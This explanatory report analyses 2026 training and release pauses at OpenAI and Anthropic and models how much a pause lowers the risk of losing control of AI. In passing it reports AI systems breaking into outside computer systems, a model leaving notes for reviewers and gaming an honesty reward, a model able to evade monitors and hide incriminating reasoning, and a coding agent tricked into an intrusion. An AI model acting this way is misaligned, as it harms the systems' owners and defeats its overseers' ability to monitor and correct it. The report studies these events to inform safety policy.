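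This fell short of the framework, which seems to promise a halt to further development of a Critical model. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but in its own posts OpenAI says only that it may be. The weaker wording left the company free to continue any Astra training and testing that met the new standard. But OpenAI did act on an ambiguous result rather than waiting for a clear one. In February, Anthropic had given ambiguous test results as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

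The pause in RL, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, gave staff two weeks to strengthen the company's research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of its work. The largest planned RL run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never paused any development because of safety concerns until then.

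OpenAI also cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason for urgency. It did not say in its two August posts how much of that research its models were doing, or whether they did less of it during the hold. Since the company had restored some code execution early on, models could presumably resume helping with at least part of the research while the largest run was on hold.

Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller ones to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It gave no date and did not say how much evidence would be enough. It is unclear whether or when the run went ahead. KTVU reports that in late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. That does not show that the larger run took place, because OpenAI could have trained that version in the smaller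 runs it had allowed to continue.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI spent at a similar rate, even $15 million would cover less than eight hours of its compute. The delay to the largest run may have cost far more, depending on how OpenAI used the chips in the meantime.

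Monitoring adds about 20 percent to inference compute, though OpenAI says this varies a lot between kinds of work, and it will continue after the pause ends. If inference took up nearly all the compute in an RL run and OpenAI added no chips, every ten weeks' worth of training would take twelve, a delay as long as the whole pause. The real delay is probably shorter, since RL also uses compute to update the model, but a lasting safeguard can slow development more than a short halt does.

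### Anthropic stops twice

Anthropic also had a triggered pause that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) quotes no general theory of pacing behind the decision.

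By the end of August most RL had resumed. The high-risk tasks still paused were each waiting for something specific, either review by a person or an updated monitor. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a blog post from early September, this pause was probably smaller than OpenAI's, and neither company came close to the broad, lasting halt that campaigners want.

Anthropic first disclosed the autumn delay on 26 October, in the filing for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches quotes the filing as saying the company had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The purpose was to protect its model weights from theft. This is presumably the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November. By then the stated purpose included better alignment as well as security, and he said the company would extend the delay if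 it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

According to Mathur, Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his explanation that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

That denial rules out, for instance, that Anthropic had caught somebody stealing its weights. But the summer's incidents could still have convinced the company that its old standard was too low. In its August post, Anthropic said the July incidents had made better cybersecurity seem even more urgent than the company had believed.

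Mathur gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of technical staff, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The 100 or more still moving included some senior team leaders. The company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. It was also improving its RL tasks and pretraining data. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

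Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but he doesn't say the delay made this possible. Better training data can make a model more capable as well as better aligned. Moving pretraining staff is stronger evidence that the delay freed effort, because they have the least to do when pretraining starts late. The delay did not directly free the RL and inference staff, so moving them must have slowed some other work.

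### Two or three days

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead modeled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and its median estimate was only two to three days. Lifland describes the case as a pretraining run that starts six weeks late while the rest of research and development carries on. He adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

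A rough calculation, which is not the group's own, shows how a six-week pause could delay Anthropic by only a few days. At the growth rates used earlier for algorithms and for the largest training runs, effective compute grows by about 35 percent in six weeks (13.5^(42/365) ≈ 1.35). If Anthropic keeps improving its methods and adding chips, the January run could have that much more effective compute than the November run would have had, which would put the company roughly back on its old path. The lasting delay would come from getting the new model's help with research six weeks later. If research went 6 percent more slowly without that help, the pause would set the company back about two and a half days (42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5).

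The result depends heavily on how much the new model would have helped. If research went 20 percent more slowly without it, the same six weeks would delay research by more than eight days. The delay would also be longer if the company couldn't use the extra chips in January, or if it had moved so many researchers to safety work that its methods improved more slowly.

Amodei's assessment seems to conflict with the estimate. UA.News reports that, in the notes to his essay, he says smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, other progress has made up for about 94 percent of the delay. But the assessment and the estimate may concern different delays. Anthropic's next model could easily be a month late, while the date when AI becomes dangerous may depend on several later models.

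A company can also fall behind its rivals without slowing frontier development much. If OpenAI releases a stronger model while Anthropic waits, Anthropic may lose customers and some of its influence, but the world gets the stronger model about as soon as it would have anyway. Amodei's comparison with rivals' schedules is therefore a good measure of what the company is giving up, but a poor measure of how much time everyone else gains.

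The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out any safety work the moved staff do. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do 600 person-weeks of work. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day, the company may be better prepared for them. How much better depends on how quickly the moved staff become useful and whether they stay after January. Many were still moving when Amodei announced the delay, so they will not all get six full weeks before training starts unless Anthropic extends the delay.

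### The two pauses side by side

| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | No specific incident, according to Amodei |
| Work stopped | Astra work below the new security standard; two weeks of RL on models meant for release; the largest planned RL run, with no end date | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks |
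| Work continued | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Smaller-scale research, customer products |
| Stated use of the time | Securing research systems, extending monitoring, gathering evidence of alignment | Protecting model weights, improving alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
| Exit condition | The security standard for Astra work; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |
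| Published evidence of redirection | Priority for safety experiments in the move to secured systems; no staff or compute figures | Dozens of staff moved and more than 100 moving; no known compute figures |

Neither company appears to have published how many chips its pause freed or how those chips were then used. OpenAI's August posts also omit how many people changed jobs. Anthropic's staff numbers are more informative, but they are self-reported and do not show how long the moves will last. Its compute breakdown covers one week in July, before the delay.

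### Other reasons to stop

The companies may have had motives besides safety. One possibility is a shortage of chips, particularly at Anthropic, whose customers want more computing power than it can supply. Postponing a large pretraining run could have let it serve more of them while it was introducing itself to stock-market investors. There is no public evidence of this, but outsiders can't rule it out without compute figures. A shortage doesn't explain OpenAI's first steps well, because the company shut down specific kinds of work that could reach the internet or execute code, including safety experiments. A company that only needed chips would have had no reason to choose those.

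Share offerings gave both companies mixed incentives. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) notes that both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar listings in the summer. They seemed to her to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause*.

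Tech Trenches puts the most emphasis on the timing. Anthropic presented the delay as a risk to investors before the listing, and Amodei presented it as safety leadership eleven days after the listing. The post concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. WPXI reports that the shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors were not very worried about losing six weeks. Still, the delay was already in the October filing, so the desire for good publicity better explains when Amodei wrote about it than why the company chose it.

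Protecting weights also has a commercial benefit. If someone stole Anthropic's next model, the company would lose much of the advantage it had paid for, whatever the thief did with the model. This doesn't make the security work less useful for safety, but it makes the delay weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety work with no commercial benefit.

Political pressure probably also played some part. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the employees' letter asking for pacing tools. But OpenAI says it restricted its research clusters immediately after the break-in, which suggests the first halt came before the letter. Axios also reported that the company's own framework required it to slow work on Astra. The letter may better explain why OpenAI announced its RL pause so publicly and called it "pacing".

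*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in the days after OpenAI's Astra announcement. A company that stops voluntarily can argue that it does not need a law to make it stop, so OpenAI would have had a political incentive to stop even if it also had good safety reasons.

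Anthropic's motives were partly political, and it said so openly. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", which he wants Congress to put into law. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that the company had been promoting in private. The draft would have let the government halt a model only with a judge's approval, which it could seek only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The contrast is a reason to doubt that Anthropic always lobbies for what Amodei recommends in public, but it doesn't show that the delay was insincere.

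The most ordinary explanation is that companies stop things to fix them. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that parts of the development process pause all the time for engineering reasons, and that companies constantly move people among capabilities, alignment and security. Companies usually announce neither, so the pauses they do announce may not be typical. OpenAI's first halt fits this explanation well, since any company whose systems had just attacked another company would probably shut some of them down during repairs.

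These explanations are compatible. The safety explanation is strongest for OpenAI's early restrictions, because they came soon after what the company had seen and covered the same kind of activity. Outsiders have to rely much more on what the companies say when judging Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's hold on its largest run.

### What difference did a trigger make?

A trigger seems to have made OpenAI act quickly. It restricted work on Astra within about a day of deciding it could not rule out Critical ability. Its engineers also knew where to begin, because the break-in had exposed specific weaknesses in the research systems.

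Anthropic's development of Mythos Preview is a smaller and clearer example. In February, staff noticed that the model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learnt to exploit a reward for honesty by adding more and more caveats. Anthropic threw away three days of training, returned to a version from before these habits appeared, and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn them again. This closely resembles the invented case of a model that tampers with tests. Staff could tell from the trigger what to repair, but the rest of the company had no reason to stop work.

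The triggers may also have steered effort towards the most visible problem. The changes OpenAI lists as completed mostly isolate its systems and monitor its models. OpenAI says it is also investing heavily in alignment, but that much of this work is still under way. Anthropic's autumn list is broader, covering training data, new algorithms and outside software as well as security. Focusing on the visible problem has a drawback if a company gets better at containing its models without learning why they attack other systems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* makes a similar argument about faulty RL tasks, saying that repairing them is worthwhile but does not solve the underlying problem.

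Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His criticism also applies to Anthropic's autumn delay, since outsiders could not have predicted it and cannot easily verify it.

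Anthropic's delay counts against the claim that only an observed problem frees effort for safety, but not against the weaker claim that an observed problem makes a company move more people to safety work. OpenAI has published fewer numbers, but that doesn't show it moved fewer people. The pauses were also at different companies, stopped different stages of training and lasted for different lengths of time. Any of these differences could matter more than whether a problem prompted the pause. For instance, pretraining and RL staff have different skills, and people may be more willing to switch to other work for six weeks than for two.

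Anthropic's two halts would make a better comparison with each other, because they happened at the same company within a few months. Anthropic stopped risky RL tasks in the summer because of specific incidents, and postponed pretraining in the autumn without such a trigger. If it published how many people changed roles and how it used its chips during each halt, outsiders could at least see which one moved more effort to safety. But the summer's incidents may have made staff more willing to take part in the autumn delay, so outsiders still could not treat that delay as entirely untriggered.

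A little more evidence will come in January. If Anthropic extends the delay because its safety work is unfinished, that will suggest its exit condition constrains the company to some degree. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company met its higher standard or simply waited six weeks, unless it publishes the standard.

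## Whether a pause stops model releases

A pause in AI development need not mean that the public gets no new models, though many people assume it does. News coverage on 30 November 2026 encouraged this assumption. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its new Claude model to January, and a model whose pretraining hasn't started is still months away from release. But a HuffPost Greece headline said that the company had put off the release itself until January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also described a six-week delay to the model's release.

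Amodei's essay that day described three separate holds, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. And it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week minimum applies only to pretraining, and the pause on releases has no set end date.

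### Four combinations

Development and releases can each stop or continue, which gives four possibilities:

| | Releases continue | Releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Development continues** | Ordinary development, or Amodei's pacing | Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
| **Development stops** | A rule that all compute must serve outside customers | Coordinated pausing after a model fails a test |

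Under coordinated pausing, a scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, developers would stop training and releasing any model that fails evaluations for dangerous capabilities, along with any similar models. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

Under the AI Futures Project's stopgap rule about outside customers, companies could not train anything, but they could keep selling access to their models, including any they had finished but not yet launched. Each company might have one or two unlaunched models, and after releasing those it would have nothing new to release. If applied strictly, the rule would also leave no compute for testing a finished model before launch or for training a smaller, cheaper version of it. An exception for safety tests seems sensible, although companies can also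 use test results to plan their next model.

A government can also stop releases. In June 2026 a government order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline but did not stop Anthropic from developing their successors. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

### When only the company has the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says the company held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches gives the dates as February to June and quotes his estimate that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 9 June the company released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards against misuse.

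During those months, Anthropic's staff could study the model, while everyone else had to rely mostly on what the company told them. Security teams were preparing for attacks by people using AI, as *Behold Mythos!* describes, but the public could only guess what this class of model could do. According to Fudan University, Anthropic cited the unreleased Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on a code optimisation task as evidence when it proposed that leading companies coordinate a slowdown. Most people who wanted to check that figure could not run the model.

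The capability gap between companies' internal models and public ones can grow even if companies don't hold models back for longer. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI is advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a four-month hold would leave the public about as far behind as an eight-month hold once did. Across METR's range, the equivalent is five to twelve months. The company can also use the unreleased model to speed up its research, which widens the gap further.

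The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that each frontier developer delay its next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the delay by two weeks after each release until it reaches a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would spend the extra time on outside testing and reviews. Release dates are public, so anyone could check whether a company had kept its word. But if the rule covered only releases, a company could go on training its next model and using the unreleased one for research.

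A company can tell the public about a model while withholding it. OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, nearly four weeks before release. Outside evaluators can also test a model that customers can't use. Anthropic limits its own staff's use, and a model that few employees can use does less to speed up research.

### What came out during the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing models around their pauses in 2026:

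| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Pauses some RL for two weeks and some Astra work | Pauses higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest RL run | |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September | | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 26 October | | Discloses the delay to pretraining |
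| 9 November | | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | | Discloses the hold on general releases |

On 19 August, Axios suggested that OpenAI's pause might put the two companies on different release schedules. Astra came out 15 days later, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that paying users and developers would get it within days. Releases of products that didn't depend on a new frontier model also continued. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers at about the time it gave details of its training pause (Kahn, 2026).

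OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company's two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training, and that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The larger RL runs that stayed on hold until late August were for future versions of Astra, so the first version didn't have to wait for them. That version's pretraining was probably complete or nearly complete when the pause began. *GPT 6*, a page of unofficial estimates, puts the end of pretraining at about July, but it also dates the RL pause to 14–28 August, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

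The released version of Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed pretraining, so the pause can explain only part of the improvement.

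The pretraining run that Anthropic put off was for a later model, so Fable 5.2 did not depend on it. Fable 5.2's pretraining must have ended well before 9 November. It is less clear whether Anthropic had finished the rest of Fable 5.2's training before deciding on the delay, and the summer's pause in risky RL tasks may have interrupted some of it.

Customers will notice the pretraining delay much later, if at all. According to *GPT 6*, OpenAI began training Astra in about January 2026, eight months before releasing it. If Anthropic's next model takes as long, starting in January 2027 would move its release from late July to about September. Until then, the company can keep improving and releasing models it has already pretrained. The pace of releases in early 2027 would therefore not show whether Anthropic had really delayed pretraining or whether it had stopped development.

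### What a release buys and what it costs

Companies are reluctant to delay releases mainly because releases bring in revenue. Astra was so popular that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to protect capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That same week, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with its rivals. When chips are this scarce, a popular release can temporarily slow research by using compute that might have trained the next model, but in the longer run the revenue pays for more chips.

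Companies also learn from how people use a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its filters sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. An executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that this would affect some legitimate scientific and security work. By November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Experience with real requests presumably helped, since testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will ask.

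Outsiders can find problems that a company missed or thought acceptable. Anthropic originally made Fable 5 give weaker help to people building frontier AI models, without telling them. Critics were furious when they read this in the model's documentation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company then decided to make the restriction visible. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. Companies could publish such findings before a release, or without one, but they have less reason to when nobody is waiting to use the model.

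The most obvious danger of releasing a model is misuse. Mediasat reports that hackers attacked seven companies in August by tricking Cursor, an AI coding agent, into treating the intrusion as an exercise. Better safeguards reduce this danger but don't remove it. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters, but a determined attacker can try many times. Withholding a model isn't completely safe either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

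Rivals can also distill a released model, as Chinese developers do with American ones. They have far less to copy from a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic has responded by making copying harder. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the latest release came with the company's strongest protections yet.

A release can also be partial, as with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This lets Anthropic sell most of the model's capabilities while restricting the most dangerous uses. The restrictions are only as effective as the filters, and Anthropic said in November that its filters were not yet good enough for more capable models.

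### Could a pause bring more benefits?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in September 2026 that a well-targeted pause could increase the benefits people get from AI, at least for a time. He thinks only a narrow part of AI is deeply dangerous, mainly models that can improve AI. He would stop companies from training models to do AI research, design chips or pursue long-term strategies that could help them take over. Companies could keep building and releasing models for mathematics, biology, chemistry and most other fields.

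He argues that AI's abilities are uneven because a model is good at whatever its data and RL tasks have taught it, and somebody has to pay for those. Companies now spend heavily on teaching models to automate AI research. If a pause stopped that, they could use the money, chips and staff time for medicine or materials science. He adds that companies racing to build self-improving AI would outbid everyone else for compute, leaving hospitals and universities with very little. A pause would also let AI companies stay rich, so they would have less reason to cheat. He accepts that in the long run other fields would advance more slowly than if AI had gone on improving itself.

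Medical AI would continue, which answers part of Amodei's objection that a pause would delay cures. Some evidence also suggests that most users would lose little. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's restriction on help with building frontier models would affect about 0.03 percent of its traffic, although Millidge would restrict a wider range of work.

The weakest premise is that training in the permitted fields won't also make models much better at AI research. Millidge thinks skills transfer poorly between fields, and doubts that a powerful biology model would spontaneously learn to improve itself. He admits that companies could exploit the grey areas, and that regulators would have to watch exactly what goes into each large training run.

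According to the Japanese site Mynavi News (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training, keeping them at the level of Opus 5.5. Many of the model's other abilities still improved, which suggests that developers can hold back particular skills to some extent. But programming also improved, and AI research involves a lot of programming. On a test of whether software maintainers would accept a model's code, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for Opus 5.5.

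Even mathematics, one of the fields Millidge considers safe, may not be easy to separate from AI research. About 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same number of Opus 5.5 agents had finished 26 percent after 18 hours and then made almost no further progress. The work was mathematical, but the agents also had to divide up a huge project, write code and keep going for more than a day. Models would need to do the same things to automate AI research.

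## How much safety an added month buys

A month's delay makes catastrophe less likely only if someone uses it to learn something that makes later models safer. Nobody has measured how much safety researchers learn in a month, so Gan uses an economic model that treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. A regulator has to write rules before finding out how productive the research is, and Gan asks which promises the regulator could keep at different levels of productivity.

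### Chips, capability, knowledge and danger

Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can do all of software engineering alone and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the lab divides its compute as the invented lab described earlier does, with 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. "Catastrophe" here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

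Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Its speed depends on how much compute the lab puts into capabilities research and on how good its AI research assistants are:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. Because of the square root, the lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. Gan assumes it rises tenfold by the end, since better models help build their successors. At full speed, capability gets halfway in 15 months and covers the rest in only three more.

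Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and y(s) is how fast the lab learns relative to its speed at the usual 5 percent share. The unknown a is the productivity of safety research relative to what Gan assumes. When a is 1 and the lab keeps to its usual share, a month of research removes about 8.3 percent of the danger from every later model. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, it learns only 2.74 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. With no compute for safety research, it still learns half as fast as usual, for instance by studying the models its customers use.

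Capability and knowledge together determine the danger:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

λ is the hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F, which could turn against its developers on any day they run it. This danger builds up month by month. The second term comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each step in capability, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion, and the hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

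If the lab develops at half speed and learns nothing in the extra time, the slowdown makes catastrophe more likely. The lab spends twice as long with each model, which doubles the danger of having them, and the danger of advancing stays the same because the lab still takes every step. In Gan's scenario, holding capabilities research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. A pause also adds months in which the lab has its current model.

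The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.386, so the probability is 75 percent.

### Seventeen months of learning

The regulator might promise that the combined hazard from all frontier companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It might also promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country cannot overtake.

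Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely having the final model would be 2.82 a month. (At that rate, catastrophe would be about 94 percent likely within a month.) This is 57 times the limit, so the lab has to learn enough to bring it down:

1. Reducing the danger 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
2. With all compute on safety research and a equal to 1, S grows by 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
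3. All the halvings together take about 17.2 months.
4. The lab has 30 months, which is the usual 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It can therefore manage only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times, as productive as Gan assumes.

If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the lab would need more than 34 months. The regulator would then have to break one of the promises, whatever mixture of pauses and slowdowns it chose. Even 0.57 is too optimistic a target, because a lab that spent 30 months only on safety research would never build the final model.

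### Learning first

Gan's own policy, "learn-then-replay", comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and builds no stronger model, while its compute quadruples. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, but a year late, using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The lab spends the rest on safety research until the final model arrives in month 30.

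At the assumed productivity of safety research, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69, the policy's risk is 8 percent, and the risk from full-speed development would be above 75 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot tell whether any policy would keep both promises.

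Customers would get no service for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services. A real company could hardly survive this without outside money. But if the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, a much milder version would be enough. The lab would spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give 21 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8 percent. Good evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable, even if it didn't make the research more productive.

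The overhang also works differently under learn-then-replay. The lab ends its year of learning with four times as many chips as it started with, but then develops AI no faster than it would have without that year. In practice, someone would have to enforce that pace.

### The same year with different uses

Gan also compares two ordinary pauses that cause about the same delay, with no level of capability arriving more than a year late. In one, all compute goes to customers. In the other, customers keep their usual share and the compute from capabilities research goes to safety. The lab learns at half its usual speed during the first pause and 2.16 times its usual speed during the second. The table gives the fall in the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent, in percentage points, with each pause at its best starting date:

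| Productivity of safety research | All compute to customers | Freed compute to safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of what Gan assumes | 6.4 | 20.8 |
| Half | 8.2 | 35.0 |
| As assumed | 12.3 | 54.8 |
| One and a half times | 16.7 | 65.5 |

The safety pause cuts the risk more at the lowest productivity of safety research than the customer pause does at the highest, which is six times the lowest. If a fifth of the compute labelled as safety research actually advances capabilities, the safety pause still cuts the risk by 48.7 points.

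Moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the risk by 29.1 points without delaying new capabilities. That is more than twice the reduction from a year's pause in which the freed compute goes to customers. Pacing, with 7.7 percent of the lab's compute going to capabilities research and 25 percent to safety, cuts the risk by 58.6 points, slightly more than the safety pause does, with the same maximum delay.

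The value of a single month depends on how many months have come before it. If a pause comes right at the start, and the lab afterwards develops at its old pace, the total hazard after n months of pause is

H = 1.386 × e^(−mn) + (0.00235/m) × (1 − e^(−mn))

The first part is the danger still ahead, which shrinks as the lab learns. The second is the danger of having the current model during the pause, which is small because that model is relatively weak. The monthly gain in knowledge, m, is 0.043 if all compute goes to customers and 0.186 if the freed compute goes to safety. Putting these into the formula gives the following risks of catastrophe:

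| Length of pause | All compute to customers | Freed compute to safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 74% | 68% |
| 3 months | 71% | 55% |
| 6 months | 66% | 37% |
| 12 months | 57% | 15% |

If the lab uses the freed compute for safety, the first month of a pause adds almost 7 percentage points and the twelfth adds between 2 and 3. These results are better than the earlier ones for a year's pause because here the lab does not use its new chips to catch up afterwards. If it does catch up, a year's pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months, which gives the lab less time to learn before that model arrives.

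### Where the numbers come from

All these figures rest on judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent and guessed that requiring outside assessors to approve each company's safety case would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that requirement as a year-long pause with the usual safety share and works backwards to the 8.3 percent a month. The model therefore shows only what would follow if that guess were right, and it can't tell us how much safety a month actually adds, because the monthly figure is derived from the guess.

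Gan also chose the hazard limit, setting it so that a lab staying just below it would use up exactly the permitted year of delay. The resulting figure happens to be close to the AI Futures Project's suggestion of 1 percent a month for each company. A looser limit would require fewer than 5.8 halvings.

Even the large gap between the two pauses depends on an assumption about how labs learn. If a lab learnt everything it needed from watching customers use its models, dedicated compute would add nothing, and the lab would learn equally fast in both pauses. Gan assumes, for illustration, that half of the usual learning happens this way. The gap would be wider if the true share were smaller.

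Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same under any of these estimates, provided the regulator tightens the hazard limit in proportion. The benefit is smaller, though, since no pause can take 55 percentage points off a risk of 10 percent. With a 36-month period instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43 percent of five-year value under learning first.

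Gan also leaves out the shortage of safety researchers, so the scenario makes more sense if AI models can do much of the research themselves. The dispute about when to pause also centres on how well models can do this research.

### Early or late

Supporters of an early pause want to avoid the danger of building stronger models, and what researchers learn early can protect people from every later model. Supporters of a late pause expect to learn more from stronger models, by studying and using them. Knowledge from a late pause also has less time to go out of date.

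In Gan's standard scenario, the best time for a year-long safety pause is at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, because capability rises slowly at first. By month nine the lab has covered less than a fifth of the capability range, so its safety research is only about a fifth more productive than at the start. By the time the research is much more productive, the models are already dangerous.

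Losing knowledge over time does little to favour waiting either. If half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best pause begins in month two, but it lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points compared with pausing at once. A substantial wait is worthwhile only when both things happen together. The best pause then begins in month nine and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. Waiting too long can be much worse. From about month 17, even a pause for safety research does more harm than good, because the lab spends it with a very dangerous model and has little left to protect against.

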